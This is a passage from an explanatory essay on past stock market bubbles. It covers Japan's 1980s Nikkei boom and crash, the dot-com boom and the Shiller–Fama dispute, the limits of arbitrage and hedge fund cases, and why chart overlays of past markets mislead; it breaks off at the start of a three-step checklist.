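Shiller, Kon-Ya and Tsutsui surveyed Japanese institutions after the 1987 crash, and in 1989 they began regular surveys of both Japanese and US institutions. In *Speculative Behavior in the Stock Markets*, they report that the two groups' average forecasts for Japanese shares over the next year differed by as much as 20 percentage points, although both groups were professionals with access to the same prices and accounts.

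In the second half of 1989, according to Barsky's reading of the surveys, most Japanese institutions thought the Nikkei was not overvalued. Many of those who disagreed still did not expect it to fall soon. Barsky argues that these beliefs are enough to keep a price high. Short selling was difficult in Tokyo, so pessimists could do little more than stay out, and the most optimistic buyers set the price. Trading volume was high at the peak and dropped as prices fell, as this theory predicts. Volatility should also have been highest at the peak, but it was not.

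Shiratsuka calls the boom euphoria, meaning that investors sincerely believed in a prosperous future that did not arrive, and rejects the idea of a rational bubble, in which investors knowingly overpay. The majority of survey respondents, who thought shares were fairly priced, fit that account. But most institutions in both countries told Shiller and colleagues that they expected the market's trend to reverse, and advised a strategy that depended on acting before it did. Some of the buying was evidently a bet on selling before prices fell. In *Why Did the Nikkei Crash?*, Shiller, Kon-Ya and Tsutsui (1996) found no unambiguous explanation of the crash in the surveys, which ran until 1994.

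### Why the Bank of Japan waited

Senior officials at the Bank of Japan were already worried in the summer of 1986 about the rapid growth of money and credit, which they compared to a pile of dry wood that a spark of inflation could set alight. In September 1987 the Bank began to tighten slightly in the money markets. Wall Street crashed a month later, and the argument spread that Japan could not raise interest rates because its low rates were holding up the world's markets. The United States and Germany raised their rates in spring 1988, but the Bank of Japan waited another year.

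The main obstacle to raising interest rates was that consumer prices were stable, and keeping them stable was the Bank of Japan's central task. Inflation was very low until about 1987 and, excluding the effect of a new sales tax, did not reach 2% until April 1990. As the money supply kept growing while inflation stayed low, many people concluded that the two were no longer linked. A central banker who raised rates would have had to tell a confident country that its economy was growing too fast, without high inflation as evidence.

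*The Asset Price Bubble and Monetary Policy* (2001), by the Bank of Japan economists Okina, Shirakawa and Shiratsuka, dates the bubble to 1987–90, when soaring asset prices coincided with rapid growth of money and credit and an overheating economy. It attributes much of the bubble to increasingly bullish expectations. In one of their calculations, as Shiratsuka summarises it, share prices in 1990 made sense only if the economy grew by 8% a year, including inflation. The economy came close to that rate in 1990, with real growth of about 5% and inflation of up to 3%, but investors were wrong to treat an exceptional year's growth as normal.

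Shiratsuka nonetheless argues that officials could not have identified the bubble with confidence while it lasted. Raising interest rates would prevent achievable growth if the economy's capacity had really improved, but keeping them low would feed the bubble if it had not. A long boom makes the choice harder, because each further year of 5% growth raises any estimate of the normal rate. Shiratsuka concludes from Japan's experience that feeding a bubble does far more damage than restricting real growth, so a central bank should begin to tighten before it is sure.

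Economists at the Bank had an obvious interest in finding that the bubble was hard to see. Outsiders have been more critical. Ben Bernanke and Mark Gertler calculated that a simple rule, based only on inflation and spare capacity, would have raised the interest rate from 4% to 8% in 1988, without anyone having to decide whether shares were overpriced. Shiratsuka replies that they counted the sales tax of April 1989 as inflation, and that the rule gives no sharp increase in the rate once the tax is excluded.

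A later stress test of the big city banks also shows how much depended on hindsight. Tokiko Shimizu and Shiratsuka estimated the potential losses on the loans these banks held in March 1990. With bankruptcy rates from 1985 to 1989, the estimate was 2.7 trillion yen. It rose to 22.8 trillion when they assumed falling land prices, loans concentrated in property and the higher default rates of 1990 to 1994. Shiratsuka regards the exercise as good enough to have predicted the scale of the bad loans, but a banker in March 1990 could only have guessed the default rates of the next four years.

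### The fall and the price of leaving early

The Bank raised its discount rate for the third time on 25 December 1989, four days before the Nikkei peaked, and took it to 6% by August 1990. In March 1990 the Ministry of Finance told banks to keep their property lending from growing faster than their total lending. By 1 October the Nikkei was down 48%. It recovered a little and ended the year at 23,849, down 39%. Land prices kept rising for a while after shares began to fall, then fell more slowly than shares had. By 1998 they were at most 20% above their 1985 level after inflation.

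French and Poterba found the 1990 fall in share prices easier to explain than the rise before it. Real interest rates went up by about one percentage point early in the year, roughly enough to account for the fall. They had concluded the opposite in their first draft, written only weeks after that increase, because they thought shares should already have fallen further if interest rates mattered so much. Shares did fall further within months.

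The Nikkei fell to 14,309 in August 1992 and to 7,055 in March 2009, 82% below its 1989 peak. It did not close above that peak until 22 February 2024.

Anyone who said in the late 1980s that Japanese shares were far too expensive was therefore right in the end, but how much an investor gained by acting on that view depended on the year they acted.

| Sold at the end of | Nikkei at the sale | Further rise by the end of 1989 | End of 1990, compared with the sale | August 1992 low, compared with the sale |
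|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 18,701 | +108% | +28% | −23% |
| 1987 | 21,564 | +80% | +11% | −34% |
| 1988 | 30,159 | +29% | −21% | −53% |
| 1989 | 38,915 | – | −39% | −63% |

An investor who sold at the end of 1986 missed a rise in which the index more than doubled. At the end of 1990, a year into the crash, the index was still 28% higher than at the sale, and it did not fall back to that level until spring 1992. If the investor had put 100 yen into Japanese government bonds yielding about 5.5%, it would have grown to about 124 yen by the end of 1990, ignoring changes in the bonds' price. The same sum left in shares would have become about 131 yen with dividends, so the early seller was still slightly behind even after shares had fallen 39%. By August 1992 the seller would have had about 135 yen, compared with roughly 80 yen in shares.

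Investors who sold their shares early only missed later gains, but someone who shorted the index at the end of 1986 would have lost more than the whole original stake by the end of 1989, before fees.

Some well-known investors left early. Jeremy Grantham sold out of Japan years before the peak. George Soros wrote in an autumn 1987 article that "this time the turning point has been reached", noting that regulators were restraining bank lending and the sources of easy money were drying up. Most of his reasoning was sound, but the Nikkei rose another 80% from the end of that year to its peak.

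### How recognisable the bubble was

Investors had better grounds for diagnosing a bubble at the time in Japan than in the American boom of 1987 or the dot-com boom. In August 1987, a reasonable change in the assumed interest rate could remove most of the apparent overpricing on Wall Street. In Tokyo, the adjusted ratio was still above 32 at the end of 1989, compared with 13.5 in the United States. Even when French and Poterba made the extreme depreciation assumption that every machine and building was a year old, the Japanese ratio was 24.8. Japan's large companies also had long records, unlike the internet companies, whose new technology had profits nobody could estimate. Forecasts of Japan's growth had slipped while share prices soared. The land market offered a separate check, since rents were not following prices.

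These signs were much better at showing that prices were high than at showing when they would fall. The reported price-earnings ratio was 58.6 at the end of 1986 and 53.7 at the end of 1989. An investor who relied on it would have been more alarmed three years before the peak than at the peak. Rising interest rates gave a later warning, but the Nikkei kept setting records for seven months after the first increase in May 1989.

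Past booms would not have helped much either. The Nikkei had doubled in three years, and in Goetzmann's data fewer than 5% of national markets that did so lost half their value in the following year. The screen for industry booms misses Japan. The valuation evidence justified putting the chance of such a fall well above 5%, but nobody had a set of similar cases to estimate how much higher.

The 34-year wait also makes 1989 prices look more inflated than they were. Shiratsuka attributes the declines after the mid-1990s to a lasting fall in Japan's growth rate, caused partly by the failure to deal with bad loans after the crash. An investor in 1989 could have worked out that land and shares were far too expensive for an economy growing at 4%. To foresee a Nikkei of 7,055, the investor would also have had to predict two decades of weak growth and how badly the banks and the government would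 handle the aftermath.

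## Third past case: the dot-com boom, and what acting on the warnings cost

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, was at about 1,300 in early December 1996. It reached a closing peak of 5,049 on 10 March 2000, fell 78% to close at 1,114 on 9 October 2002, and did not pass its old peak until April 2015. The S&P 500, which also covers banks, oil companies and shops, roughly doubled between December 1996 and March 2000 and then lost 49%. Prominent economists gave warnings on known dates, some of them years before the crash, so we can calculate what an investor would have gained or lost by following each one.

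### The warnings and the level of the market

On 3 December 1996, with the S&P 500 at 748, Shiller and John Campbell of Harvard told the Board of the Federal Reserve that the long-run outlook for shares was poor. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *They called him “Mr. Bubble”*, the pair handed out a chart that compared CAPE at each date with share returns over the next ten years. High ratios had been followed by low returns, and CAPE was above 25, higher than at any time since 1929. Ordinary price-earnings ratios looked almost normal because profits were booming too.

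Campbell and Shiller (2001) explain the reasoning behind the chart in *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook*. If the ratio of dividends to prices keeps returning to its average, then an unusually low ratio must be followed by fast growth in dividends, weak share prices, or some of each. Under the random-walk theory nobody can forecast prices, so the ratio would have to return to its average through changes in dividends. Campbell and Shiller checked this with US data from 1872 onwards. For each year, they measured how much dividends and prices grew, after inflation, before the ratio next crossed its average of 4.65%. The starting ratio explained 63% of the variation in price growth but only 0.25% of the variation in dividend growth, so in the past the ratio had returned to its average almost entirely through changes in prices.

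An investor could not use that result directly, because the wait for the next crossing had lasted anywhere from one year to twenty. Over fixed periods the ratios forecast prices less well:

| Ratio at the start | Period | Variation in price growth explained |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends to price | One year | Less than 1% |
| Dividends to price | Ten years | 9% |
| CAPE | Ten years | 30% |

Even the 30% comes from limited evidence, since the data contain only about a dozen non-overlapping ten-year periods. But Campbell and Shiller were forecasting a decade, and the table shows why they did not try to forecast 1997 alone.

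Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, spoke two days later, when the S&P 500 was at 744. In *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*, Greenspan (1996) first gave a respectable reason for high share prices: low inflation reduces uncertainty and so lowers the return that investors require. He then asked, "how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values". He did not answer the question, although people remember the speech as a warning. He added that central bankers need not worry about a collapsing bubble unless it threatens the rest of the economy, and pointed out that the 1987 crash had done little damage. Elfenbein (2014), in *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18*, records that the S&P 500 fell by 0.64% the next day. By March 2000 the whole US market had returned another 114%, including dividends.

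Neither warning was about internet companies in particular. Lichtenberg (2026) notes that nobody was yet talking about a "dot-com bubble" when Greenspan spoke.

The later warnings were much better timed. Shiller's book *Irrational Exuberance*, which argued that the market had the features of a speculative bubble, came out within weeks of the peak. On 14 March 2000, two trading days after the Nasdaq's record, *The Wall Street Journal* published *Big-Cap Tech Stocks Are a Sucker Bet* by Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the Wharton School. Siegel was best known for recommending shares as a long-term investment, and his article warned only about large technology companies, some of which sold for more than 100 times their yearly earnings.

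Earnings must grow very fast to justify such a price. Suppose investors in a company at 100 times earnings want a return of 10% a year, and the company pays no dividends. After ten years, the share price must be 2.6 times as high. If the company has matured by then and sells for 20 times earnings, its earnings must have grown thirteenfold, or by 29% a year for ten years. Small companies sometimes grow that fast, but it is much harder for a company that is already among the largest in the world.

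| Warning | S&P 500 | Further rise to the peak | October 2002 low, compared with the warning | Nasdaq at its October 2002 low, compared with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and Shiller, 3 December 1996 | 748 | +104% | +4% | about −14% |
| Greenspan, 5 December 1996 | 744 | +105% | +4% | about −14% |
| Siegel, 14 March 2000 | 1,359 | +12% | −43% | −76% |

Greenspan did not repeat the warning with any force as prices climbed. In an August 2002 speech called *Economic Volatility*, he explained why the Federal Reserve had not acted. He said it had recognised that a bubble was very hard to identify with certainty until it burst. He also doubted that a central bank could deflate a bubble it had identified early without causing a serious downturn. Having let the bubble grow, he had a motive to make both claims. The second could be true even if the first were false, but an investor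 only needs to know whether to own the shares, not how to deflate a bubble safely.

### The dispute over Shiller's 1996 call

Fama uses Shiller's December 1996 call as an example of why bubble warnings are worth little. Greenwood and colleagues summarise his argument in an early version of their paper. Share prices doubled after the call, and even at their 2003 low they were higher than on the day it was made. An investor who had sold on the warning and waited for the crash could not have bought back at a lower price.

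The price figures are correct. The S&P 500 bottomed at 777 in October 2002 and, after a partial recovery, fell again to 801 in March 2003, both above 748. But these figures leave out the interest an investor could earn after selling. Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, paid about 5% a year in the late 1990s, while shares paid dividends of less than 2%. The approximate gains since 3 December 1996, before tax and inflation, were as follows.

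| Date | S&P 500, price only | S&P 500 with dividends | Treasury bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2000 (peak) | +104% | +114% | +18% |
| 9 October 2002 (low) | +4% | +13% | +29% |
| Early December 2006 (ten years on) | +87% | +119% | +42% |
| 9 March 2009 (low) | −10% | +11% | +52% |

So someone who sold on the day of the presentation and moved into bills was ahead at the 2002 low, with $129 for every $113 held by someone who kept their shares. Fama's comparison of price levels does not show this. But shares were well ahead again by the end of 2003, and the seller regained the lead only in the crash of 2008 and 2009. To profit from the 1996 warning, an investor had to sell, wait almost six years while the market doubled and then halved, and buy again within a few months of the bottom. The warning was no help in deciding when to buy again, because CAPE was still above 20 at the 2002 low,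 compared with a long-run average of about 16, and an investor who trusted it would have stayed out.

Fama later put the objection more strongly, saying in a 2016 debate filmed by Chicago Booth Review that the market "never goes back to that point", meaning the "irrational exuberance" level. This is wrong for the S&P 500, which closed below its December 1996 level on several days in February and March 2009 and reached 677. The Dow did stay above its level, but only just. It stood at 6,437 when Greenspan spoke, according to Currency Thoughts' *Irrational Exuberance Revisited* (2008), and its lowest close in 2009 was 6,547. After inflation, the S&P 500 was about a third lower in March 2009 than in December 1996.

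Counting the 2009 low in Shiller's favour would be generous, though. It came more than twelve years after the presentation, at the bottom of a banking crisis that followed a boom in house prices. A prediction of a crash will nearly always come true if it is given twelve years and a crash from any cause counts.

The fairest way to test the forecast is over its own ten-year period. *Semi-Rational Exuberance*, which the economist Bradford DeLong wrote for Project Syndicate as that decade was ending, describes the forecast as a zero return after inflation, including dividends. Investors instead earned about 6% a year and nearly doubled their money. Fortune (2016) similarly reports that shares returned 8.5% a year before inflation in the ten years from August 1996, when CAPE reached 25.

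DeLong had found the forecast convincing in 1996 and looked for reasons it failed. Productivity had grown faster than expected, a larger share of the economy's income had gone to profits, and investors had become more willing to bear risk, which raised normal price-earnings ratios by perhaps 20%. DeLong attributes about a third of the forecast's failure to each. If that is right, the market of 1996 was not badly overpriced given what followed, though hardly anyone could have known it then.

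Another reading is that the decade happened to end while stocks were still expensive, before the fall in CAPE that Campbell and Shiller expected. CAPE was about 27 in December 2006, almost the same as at the time of the presentation, and about 13 in March 2009. Both readings fit the data. The forecast still counts as a miss because it was for that decade.

Campbell and Shiller's next forecast was much more accurate. At the start of 2000, dividends were only 1.2% of share prices, and CAPE was 44.9, far above the previous record of 28, which they date to 1929. Their regression on the dividend ratio implied that share prices would fall about 45% after inflation over ten years, and that investors would lose about 36% including dividends. (The paper gives the first loss as 55%, but the forecast fall of 0.6 in the logarithm of the price would leave 55% of the value.) The actual losses were roughly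 39% and 29%. The regression on CAPE gave an even worse outlook, but Campbell and Shiller wrote that they did not find it credible, because CAPE was so far outside its past range that a straight line could not be trusted.

This success should also count for less than it seems to, because the figures for January 2000 appeared in a paper written at the beginning of 2001, when prices had already begun to fall. The two ten-year periods also share seven years, so one miss and one near-hit from the same method amount to less than two separate tests. Fama told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2013) that a forecaster who predicted the next ten bubbles would be convincing. Shiller joked in reply that this would probably be possible, given a long enough life. When each forecast takes a decade to test, it does take very long to gather enough results to judge a forecaster.

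Clarke (2014) suggests a weaker claim that both sides could accept. Shiller had said that when prices are high relative to fundamentals, either the fundamentals rise or the price falls. Clarke thinks the second possibility should be that prices rise more slowly. An investor who believed Clarke's version in 1996 would have expected a decade of mediocre returns and perhaps held fewer shares, but would have had no reason to sell everything.

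Fama's objection fails even on price for one part of the market, the Nasdaq, whose 2002 low was about 14% below its December 1996 level. But the economists who spoke that month were talking about shares in general, so they can't claim to have forecast the technology crash.

### Whether internet shares were overpriced

Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson of New York University studied internet companies in *DotCom Mania* (2003). The companies' shares returned more than 1,000% between the start of 1998 and February 2000, when they made up 6% of the value of all listed US companies and a fifth of trading volume. By the end of 2000, the shares had lost the whole gain.

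Ofek and Richardson attribute the rise to investors' very different opinions about the internet. Those who thought the shares absurdly expensive had trouble selling them short, so the optimists set the price. Lock-up agreements provide a test of this idea. When a company first sells shares to the public, its founders and early backers usually promise not to sell theirs for about six months. The end date is public from the start, so if the price already reflected everyone's opinion, the end of the lock-up should have little effect on it. But internet shares did much worse than comparable investments after their lock-ups ended, by as much as 33% on average over the longer periods that Ofek and Richardson measured. Because so many companies had gone public in 1999, an unprecedented quantity of shares became free for sale in the first half of 2000, and insiders sold. Ofek and Richardson connect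 this new supply with the bursting of the bubble.

The timing fits, but many things happened in spring 2000, and the lock-ups ended while all technology shares were falling. There is also direct evidence against the part about short selling. In *Options and the Bubble* (2006), Robert Battalio and Paul Schultz studied share options, contracts that let a trader bet against a share without borrowing it. If pessimists had been unable to act, the price implied by options should have dropped below the share price. Battalio and Schultz found almost no gap, and concluded that ordinary investors could have bet against internet shares quite cheaply. The pessimists may therefore have chosen not to act.

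Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi go further. Their paper *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006) answers its title with "not necessarily". They argue that uncertainty about a company's future growth raises its value, and the constant-growth formula shows why. Take a share with a required return of 7%:

- If investors know that dividends will grow by 3% a year, the share is worth 1/(0.07 − 0.03) = 25 times next year's dividend.
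- If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the share is worth 16.7 times the dividend in the first case and 50 times in the second. The average is 33.3.

Expected growth is 3% in both cases, but the uncertain share is worth a third more, because high growth adds more to the value than low growth takes away. Once the actual growth rate is known, the price has a 50% chance of halving, from 33.3 to 16.7. After such a drop, the earlier price looks irrational even though nobody made a mistake.

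The effect depends on a low required return. At 10% instead of 7%, the same uncertainty raises the value by only 9%, from 14.3 to 15.6 times the dividend. Pástor and Veronesi find the same in their full model, which uses uncertain profitability instead of dividends. They calculated how uncertain investors would have needed to be to justify the Nasdaq's prices at the peak, and judged that level of uncertainty high but plausible. It would also help explain why Nasdaq shares moved so much from day to day.

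A single crash can't refute this argument, because a crash is one of the outcomes it allows. Its weakness is that Pástor and Veronesi work backwards from the price to the amount of uncertainty that would justify it. Enough uncertainty will justify almost any price, so the argument depends on whether their figure is plausible, and there is no independent measurement of what investors in 2000 thought possible. If the argument is right, buyers of such shares should do about as well as other investors on average over many booms. Greenwood and colleagues found flat average returns after industry booms, no worse than the market's, which is consistent with this.

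But uncertainty about growth cannot explain every price of the time. On 2 March 2000 the network company 3Com sold about 5% of Palm, its handheld computer subsidiary, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, at about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed that day at $95, so each 3Com share carried a claim to more than $140 of Palm stock, yet 3Com closed at $82. These prices implied that the rest of 3Com was worth about minus $60 a share.

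Palm's future was uncertain, but the same uncertainty applied to the Palm shares that 3Com held. In the 2016 debate, Fama suggested that the rest of such a company might be losing money. Thaler, who had studied the case with Lamont, answered that the rest of 3Com was the only profitable part. As with the CUBA fund, Fama treated the case as an anecdote, while Thaler wondered why prices should be more accurate where nobody can check them. The Palm case makes it hard to maintain that prices in March 2000 were generally reliable, but it doesn't show how far the Nasdaq as a whole was above its value.

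### Why informed traders did not correct the prices

In textbook theory, traders who recognise that a share is overpriced sell it until the price is right. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), pointed out that most such traders manage other people's money. Their clients cannot tell whether a manager's analysis is good, so they judge by results. When an overpriced share becomes more overpriced, a manager who has bet against it loses money, the clients withdraw, and the manager has to close the bet when its potential profit is greatest. A manager who foresees this will bet less from the start.

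In Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) the traders have no impatient clients, and the bubble survives anyway. The model works like this:

1. A price starts to grow faster than the asset's value. Professional traders notice one after another, and none of them knows how many noticed earlier.
2. No trader alone can stop the rise. The price breaks only when a sufficient share of the professionals have sold.
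3. Until then, each month in the market earns more than a month in cash, so each trader wants to leave shortly before the break and no earlier.

In an invented example, a share rises by 3% a month during a bubble and loses half its price when the bubble ends, while cash earns 0.5% a month. Holding the share for one more month earns 2.5% more than cash if the bubble survives and loses about 50% if it does not. Holding is therefore the better bet as long as the chance of the bubble ending that month is below about 5%. A trader who may have been among the first to notice the bubble will think the chance is lower than that and keep the share.

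Since everyone reasons this way, a bubble can last for some time after all the professionals know about it. It can also end on news unrelated to value, if the news leads enough traders to sell at the same moment. This would explain why nobody has found a convincing trigger for the break in March 2000. But the model assumes an overpriced asset and a supply of less rational buyers, so it can show how a bubble might persist but is not evidence that one existed.

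Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel looked for such behaviour in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004). Hedge funds can sell short and borrow, and they charge high fees for their skill, so they should have been the investors most likely to correct the price. Large managers must report their US shareholdings to the regulator every quarter. Using these reports for 1998 to 2000, Brunnermeier and Nagel found that hedge funds held more of the expensive technology shares than an index fund would have. The funds also tended to cut their holdings in particular companies shortly before those companies' shares fell, and their technology shares did better than similar ones.

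The reports list only shares that a fund owns, so a fund with large short positions would look more bullish than it was. Brunnermeier and Nagel therefore checked the funds' overall returns, which also moved with technology shares as though the funds had a net stake in them. Their evidence suggests that many professionals knew the shares were expensive and deliberately held them to profit from the rise. That doesn't make riding a bubble a good plan for others, and one of the most successful traders of the period failed at it.

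### Robertson, Druckenmiller and Dye

Julian Robertson's Tiger Management, one of the largest hedge fund firms in the world, refused to buy technology shares that it could not value. It owned cheap shares in older industries, which fell while the Nasdaq soared. Tiger managed about $22 billion in August 1998. It lost 19% in 1999, while the S&P 500 returned 21%, and clients withdrew $7.7 billion in all. On 30 March 2000, twenty days after the Nasdaq peaked, Robertson told the remaining investors that the funds would close because he did not want to risk their money in a market that made no sense to him.

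Robertson's closure of Tiger is the standard illustration of Shleifer and Vishny's argument. It fits well, but avoiding technology stocks was only part of the trouble. Tiger had also lost about $2 billion on a bet against the yen in October 1998, and its very large holding in the airline US Airways did badly.

Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the Quantum Fund for George Soros, bet about $200 million against internet shares early in 1999 and lost about $600 million within weeks as they kept rising. He then changed sides, bought technology shares, and finished the year up 35%. In January 2000 the fund sold them as too expensive. But prices kept rising, other managers at the firm were making money, and he bought back billions of dollars' worth close to the top. The fund was down by more than a fifth for the year when he resigned at the end of April. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it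 was the ninth," he told reporters, meaning that the boom had been closer to its end than they thought.

Druckenmiller correctly identified the bubble in early 1999 and again in January 2000. He lost money the first time because he acted a year too early, and the second time because he could not bear to stick to his judgment.

Tony Dye, chief investment officer of Phillips & Drew, a London firm that managed pension funds, decided in the mid-1990s that British shares were overpriced. He stuck to that view and kept billions of pounds in cash. Newspapers called him "Dr Doom". In 1999 the firm ranked 66th out of 67 British pension fund managers, and many clients left. Dye left at the start of March 2000. The FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had peaked in the last trading days of December 1999, and the Nasdaq peaked about a week after he left.

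Dye's forecast did better than Shiller's on Fama's test. The FTSE 100 was at 4,119 at the end of 1996 and peaked at 6,930. In March 2003 it fell to 3,287, a fifth below its 1996 level, while cash had earned good interest. A pension fund that had followed Dye throughout would have done well by then. Few did, because trustees who compare managers every year seldom wait six years for a forecast to come true. Jeremy Grantham's firm, which also stayed out of technology shares, lost clients too but survived.

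These managers are famous because each left within weeks of the peak. Nobody has a list of the managers who left after betting against shares whose rise proved lasting. Still, the pattern is what one would expect of anyone paid by the year. Thaler said in the 2016 debate that any hedge fund that bet on cheap companies against expensive, fast-growing ones in the late 1990s would have gone out of business.

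### A short sale with actual figures

Greenwood and colleagues' screen for industry booms flagged both computer software and hardware in March 1999. That would have been an excellent call by most standards, since both industries crashed within the study's two-year limit. We can use their figures to check what a short seller would have gone through.

Suppose an investor sells $100 of each industry's shares short at the end of that month. US rules require the investor to put up $50 for each position, so that the broker holds $150, and the broker will demand more whenever the investor's own stake drops below 30% of what the shares now cost. If the shares cost P, the stake is 150 − P, and the demand comes when

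150 − P < 0.3P, or P > 115.

A rise of about 15% is therefore enough. Software rose by 59% before it peaked, and hardware by 113%.

| | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Months from the flag to the peak | 11 | 17 |
| Loss on the $100 position at the peak | $59 | $113 |
| Own money needed to keep the position open | $107 | $177 |
| Return of the shares after two years | −36% | −32% |
| Gain on the position after two years | $36 | $32 |
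| Gain on the money needed | 34% | 18% |

These gains leave out the fees for borrowing the shares and the interest on the investor's deposit. Treasury bills returned about 11% over the two years at no risk. The hardware bet earned only a little more, and at its worst it had lost more than the shares were worth when the investor sold them short. The calculation also assumes that the investor knew from the start how much money to keep in reserve.

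An investor who lacked the money, or whose clients lost patience, would have had to close part of the position near the top. If the software investor bought back half the shares at the peak, that half lost $29.50 and the other half later gained $18, for a total loss of $11.50 even though the industry fell by 36%. With hardware, buying back half at the peak would have turned a gain of $32 into a loss of $40.50.

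Balancing the bet with an equal investment in the whole market would still have led to heavy losses in the first twelve months, when software beat the market by 36 percentage points and hardware by 85. Buying put options, which gain when a share falls, would have removed the danger of ruin, because the buyer cannot lose more than the options cost. But a one-year option bought in March 1999 would have expired worthless, with the shares still far above their starting price.

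The same information that was close to useless for betting on a fall could support a decision to sell, and investors who sold shares they already owned had a much easier time. By March 2001, each $100 moved into Treasury bills had grown to $111, while $100 left in software had shrunk to $64 and $100 left in hardware to $68. The sellers had to watch other people get richer for a year or more, but no broker could force a sale at the worst moment.

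Both examples come from booms that later crashed, which nobody could have known in March 1999. The 40 US industries that the screen flagged returned zero on average over the following two years, so an investor who bet $100 against each of them would have broken even before fees. One of those bets, against software when the screen first flagged it in August 1978, would have lost $128.

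## Check claims that today's market resembles an earlier one

Many claims of a bubble are based on a comparison with an earlier market, most often that of 1929 or 1999. But the famous crashes differ considerably from one another. The table compares the three past cases at their peaks. For March 2000, it gives the Nasdaq Composite figure first and the S&P 500 figure in brackets.

| | S&P 500, August 1987 | Nikkei 225, December 1989 | Nasdaq (S&P 500), March 2000 |
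|---|---|---|---|
| Rise over two years | about 80% | 80% | about 190% (38%) |
| Rise over five years | about 185% | 237% | about 530% (205%) |
| Valuation | 22 times past earnings; CAPE 18 | 54 times earnings; 33 after adjustment | Some leaders above 100 times earnings (CAPE about 45) |
| Interest rates | Bond yields up from 7.5% to at least 8.4% in the year | Discount rate up from 2.5% to 4.25% in seven months | Federal Reserve's main rate up from 4.75% to 5.75% in eight months |
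| Credit | Borrowing to pay for takeovers | Bank loans secured on land | Telecom bonds, investors' loans from brokers |
| Share issuance | Negative: companies retired more than they issued | Heavy | Heavy: 476 new listings in 1999 |
| Breadth | Most industries | Nearly all shares, and land | Mainly technology |
| Fall from the peak | 33% in eight weeks | 48% in nine months, 63% in 32 months | 78% in 31 months (49%) |
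| Years to regain the peak | 2 | 34 | 15 (7) |

In all three cases prices had nearly tripled or more within five years, interest rates were rising, and shares looked expensive, though only mildly so on CAPE in 1987. Each boom also involved heavy borrowing, but by takeover firms before the 1987 crash, property companies in Japan and telecom companies in the dot-com boom. Heavy issuance preceded only two of the three crashes. The dot-com boom was the only one concentrated in a narrow part of the market, and no country but Japan had a land boom of the same size.

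The three cases in the table were chosen because they crashed, so the features they share are weak evidence. Some booms also continue after interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from 3% to 6% in the year to February 1995, and the S&P 500 never fell by more than about 9%.

Even a correct comparison could have misled an investor about what to do. Holding on for two years was the best response to a crash like the one in 1987, but an investor facing one like Japan's should have sold everything.

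### Laying one chart over another

A chart overlay plots current prices over those of an earlier period to suggest that they will keep following the same path. The best-known success is that of the fund manager Paul Tudor Jones, whose research director, Peter Borish, laid the US market of the 1980s over that of the 1920s. *Trader*, a documentary filmed before the 1987 crash, shows Jones predicting a violent decline within 10 to 20 months. Jones's fund returned 62% in October 1987, according to Jack Schwager's book of interviews, *Market Wizards* (1989).

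The chart was less impressive than Jones's profit. According to Sebastian Mallaby's history of hedge funds, *More Money Than God* (2010), Borish later admitted that he had adjusted the starting points of the two series until they fitted. Jones told Schwager that he had expected a collapse since mid-1986, but the Dow rose by more than 40% from then to its peak. He had reasons besides the chart to bet on a crash that Monday, including Friday's record volume of selling and a weekend dispute between the United States and West Germany over the dollar.

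The 1987 market stopped resembling the 1929 one soon after the crash. After its 1929 peak, the Dow fell 89% by July 1932 and took 25 years to recover. After October 1987, it recovered fully within two years, and an investor who kept following the 1929 pattern would have missed that recovery.

Another chart comparing the market with 1929 spread widely in early 2014. The market analysts Tom McClellan and Tom DeMark had lined up the Dow since mid-2012 with the Dow of 1928 and 1929, and Mark Hulbert of MarketWatch reported on 11 February that the chart was gaining attention. If the match had continued, the Dow would soon have plunged. It closed at 15,995 that day and ended the year at 17,823. Its worst fall over the following two years was about 14%.

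The match depended on the chart's two vertical axes. Over the stretch shown, the earlier Dow had risen by about 80% and the modern one by about 30%. When each line has its own axis, whoever draws the chart can stretch the smaller rise to look as large as the other. On a single percentage scale, the two lines separate almost immediately. The Dow lost 48% between September and November 1929, but the same drop on the modern axis of the 2014 chart implies a fall of only about 24%.

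### Why rising lines match by chance

In *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926), the British statistician George Udny Yule reported a correlation of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match) between the death rate and the Church of England's share of English marriages from 1866 to 1911. Both fell over the period, but neither caused the other.

A little arithmetic shows how easily this happens. Suppose two unrelated indices each climb steadily by R points over some period, with independent fluctuations of typical size σ around the trend. In a long sample, the correlation between them is about

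(R²/12) / (R²/12 + σ²)

If two price series each climb steadily by 30 points, with unrelated fluctuations that have a standard deviation of 3 points, their correlation is about 0.89. The climb has a variance of 75 and the fluctuations have a variance of 9, which gives 75/(75 + 9). Changing the scale of either axis doesn't change the correlation, so a 30% rise can correlate almost perfectly with an 80% rise.

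Series with no built-in trend can also match by chance. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974), Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one on the other. The usual test, which should give a false positive 5% of the time, found a significant relationship in about three-quarters of their trials. The test treats the 50 observations as separate pieces of evidence, but a random walk that is unusually high one month will probably be high the next month too, so the observations contain far less information than 50 independent ones would.

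The usual way to check a claimed resemblance is to compare monthly changes instead of levels. If the new market is retracing the old one, its good and bad months should come in the same order. Two unrelated series of 18 monthly changes have about a one in forty chance of a correlation above 0.47.

Even that test fails if somebody has searched for the match. US share prices since 1871 contain about a hundred separate 18-month stretches, so two or three of them should pass by luck against any current market. Sliding the start date a month at a time or stretching one of the time axes gives many more chances to find a match. Even a small change in the start date can make a large difference, as the 185% rise in the five years before the 1987 peak becomes almost 230% if measured from two weeks earlier, at the low of August 1982.

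### Three steps for checking a comparison

A comparison is more useful if it concerns causes instead of the shape of a line. Three steps make it possible to check one:

1. Name the mechanism that the two markets are supposed to share, such as forced selling by portfolio insurers.
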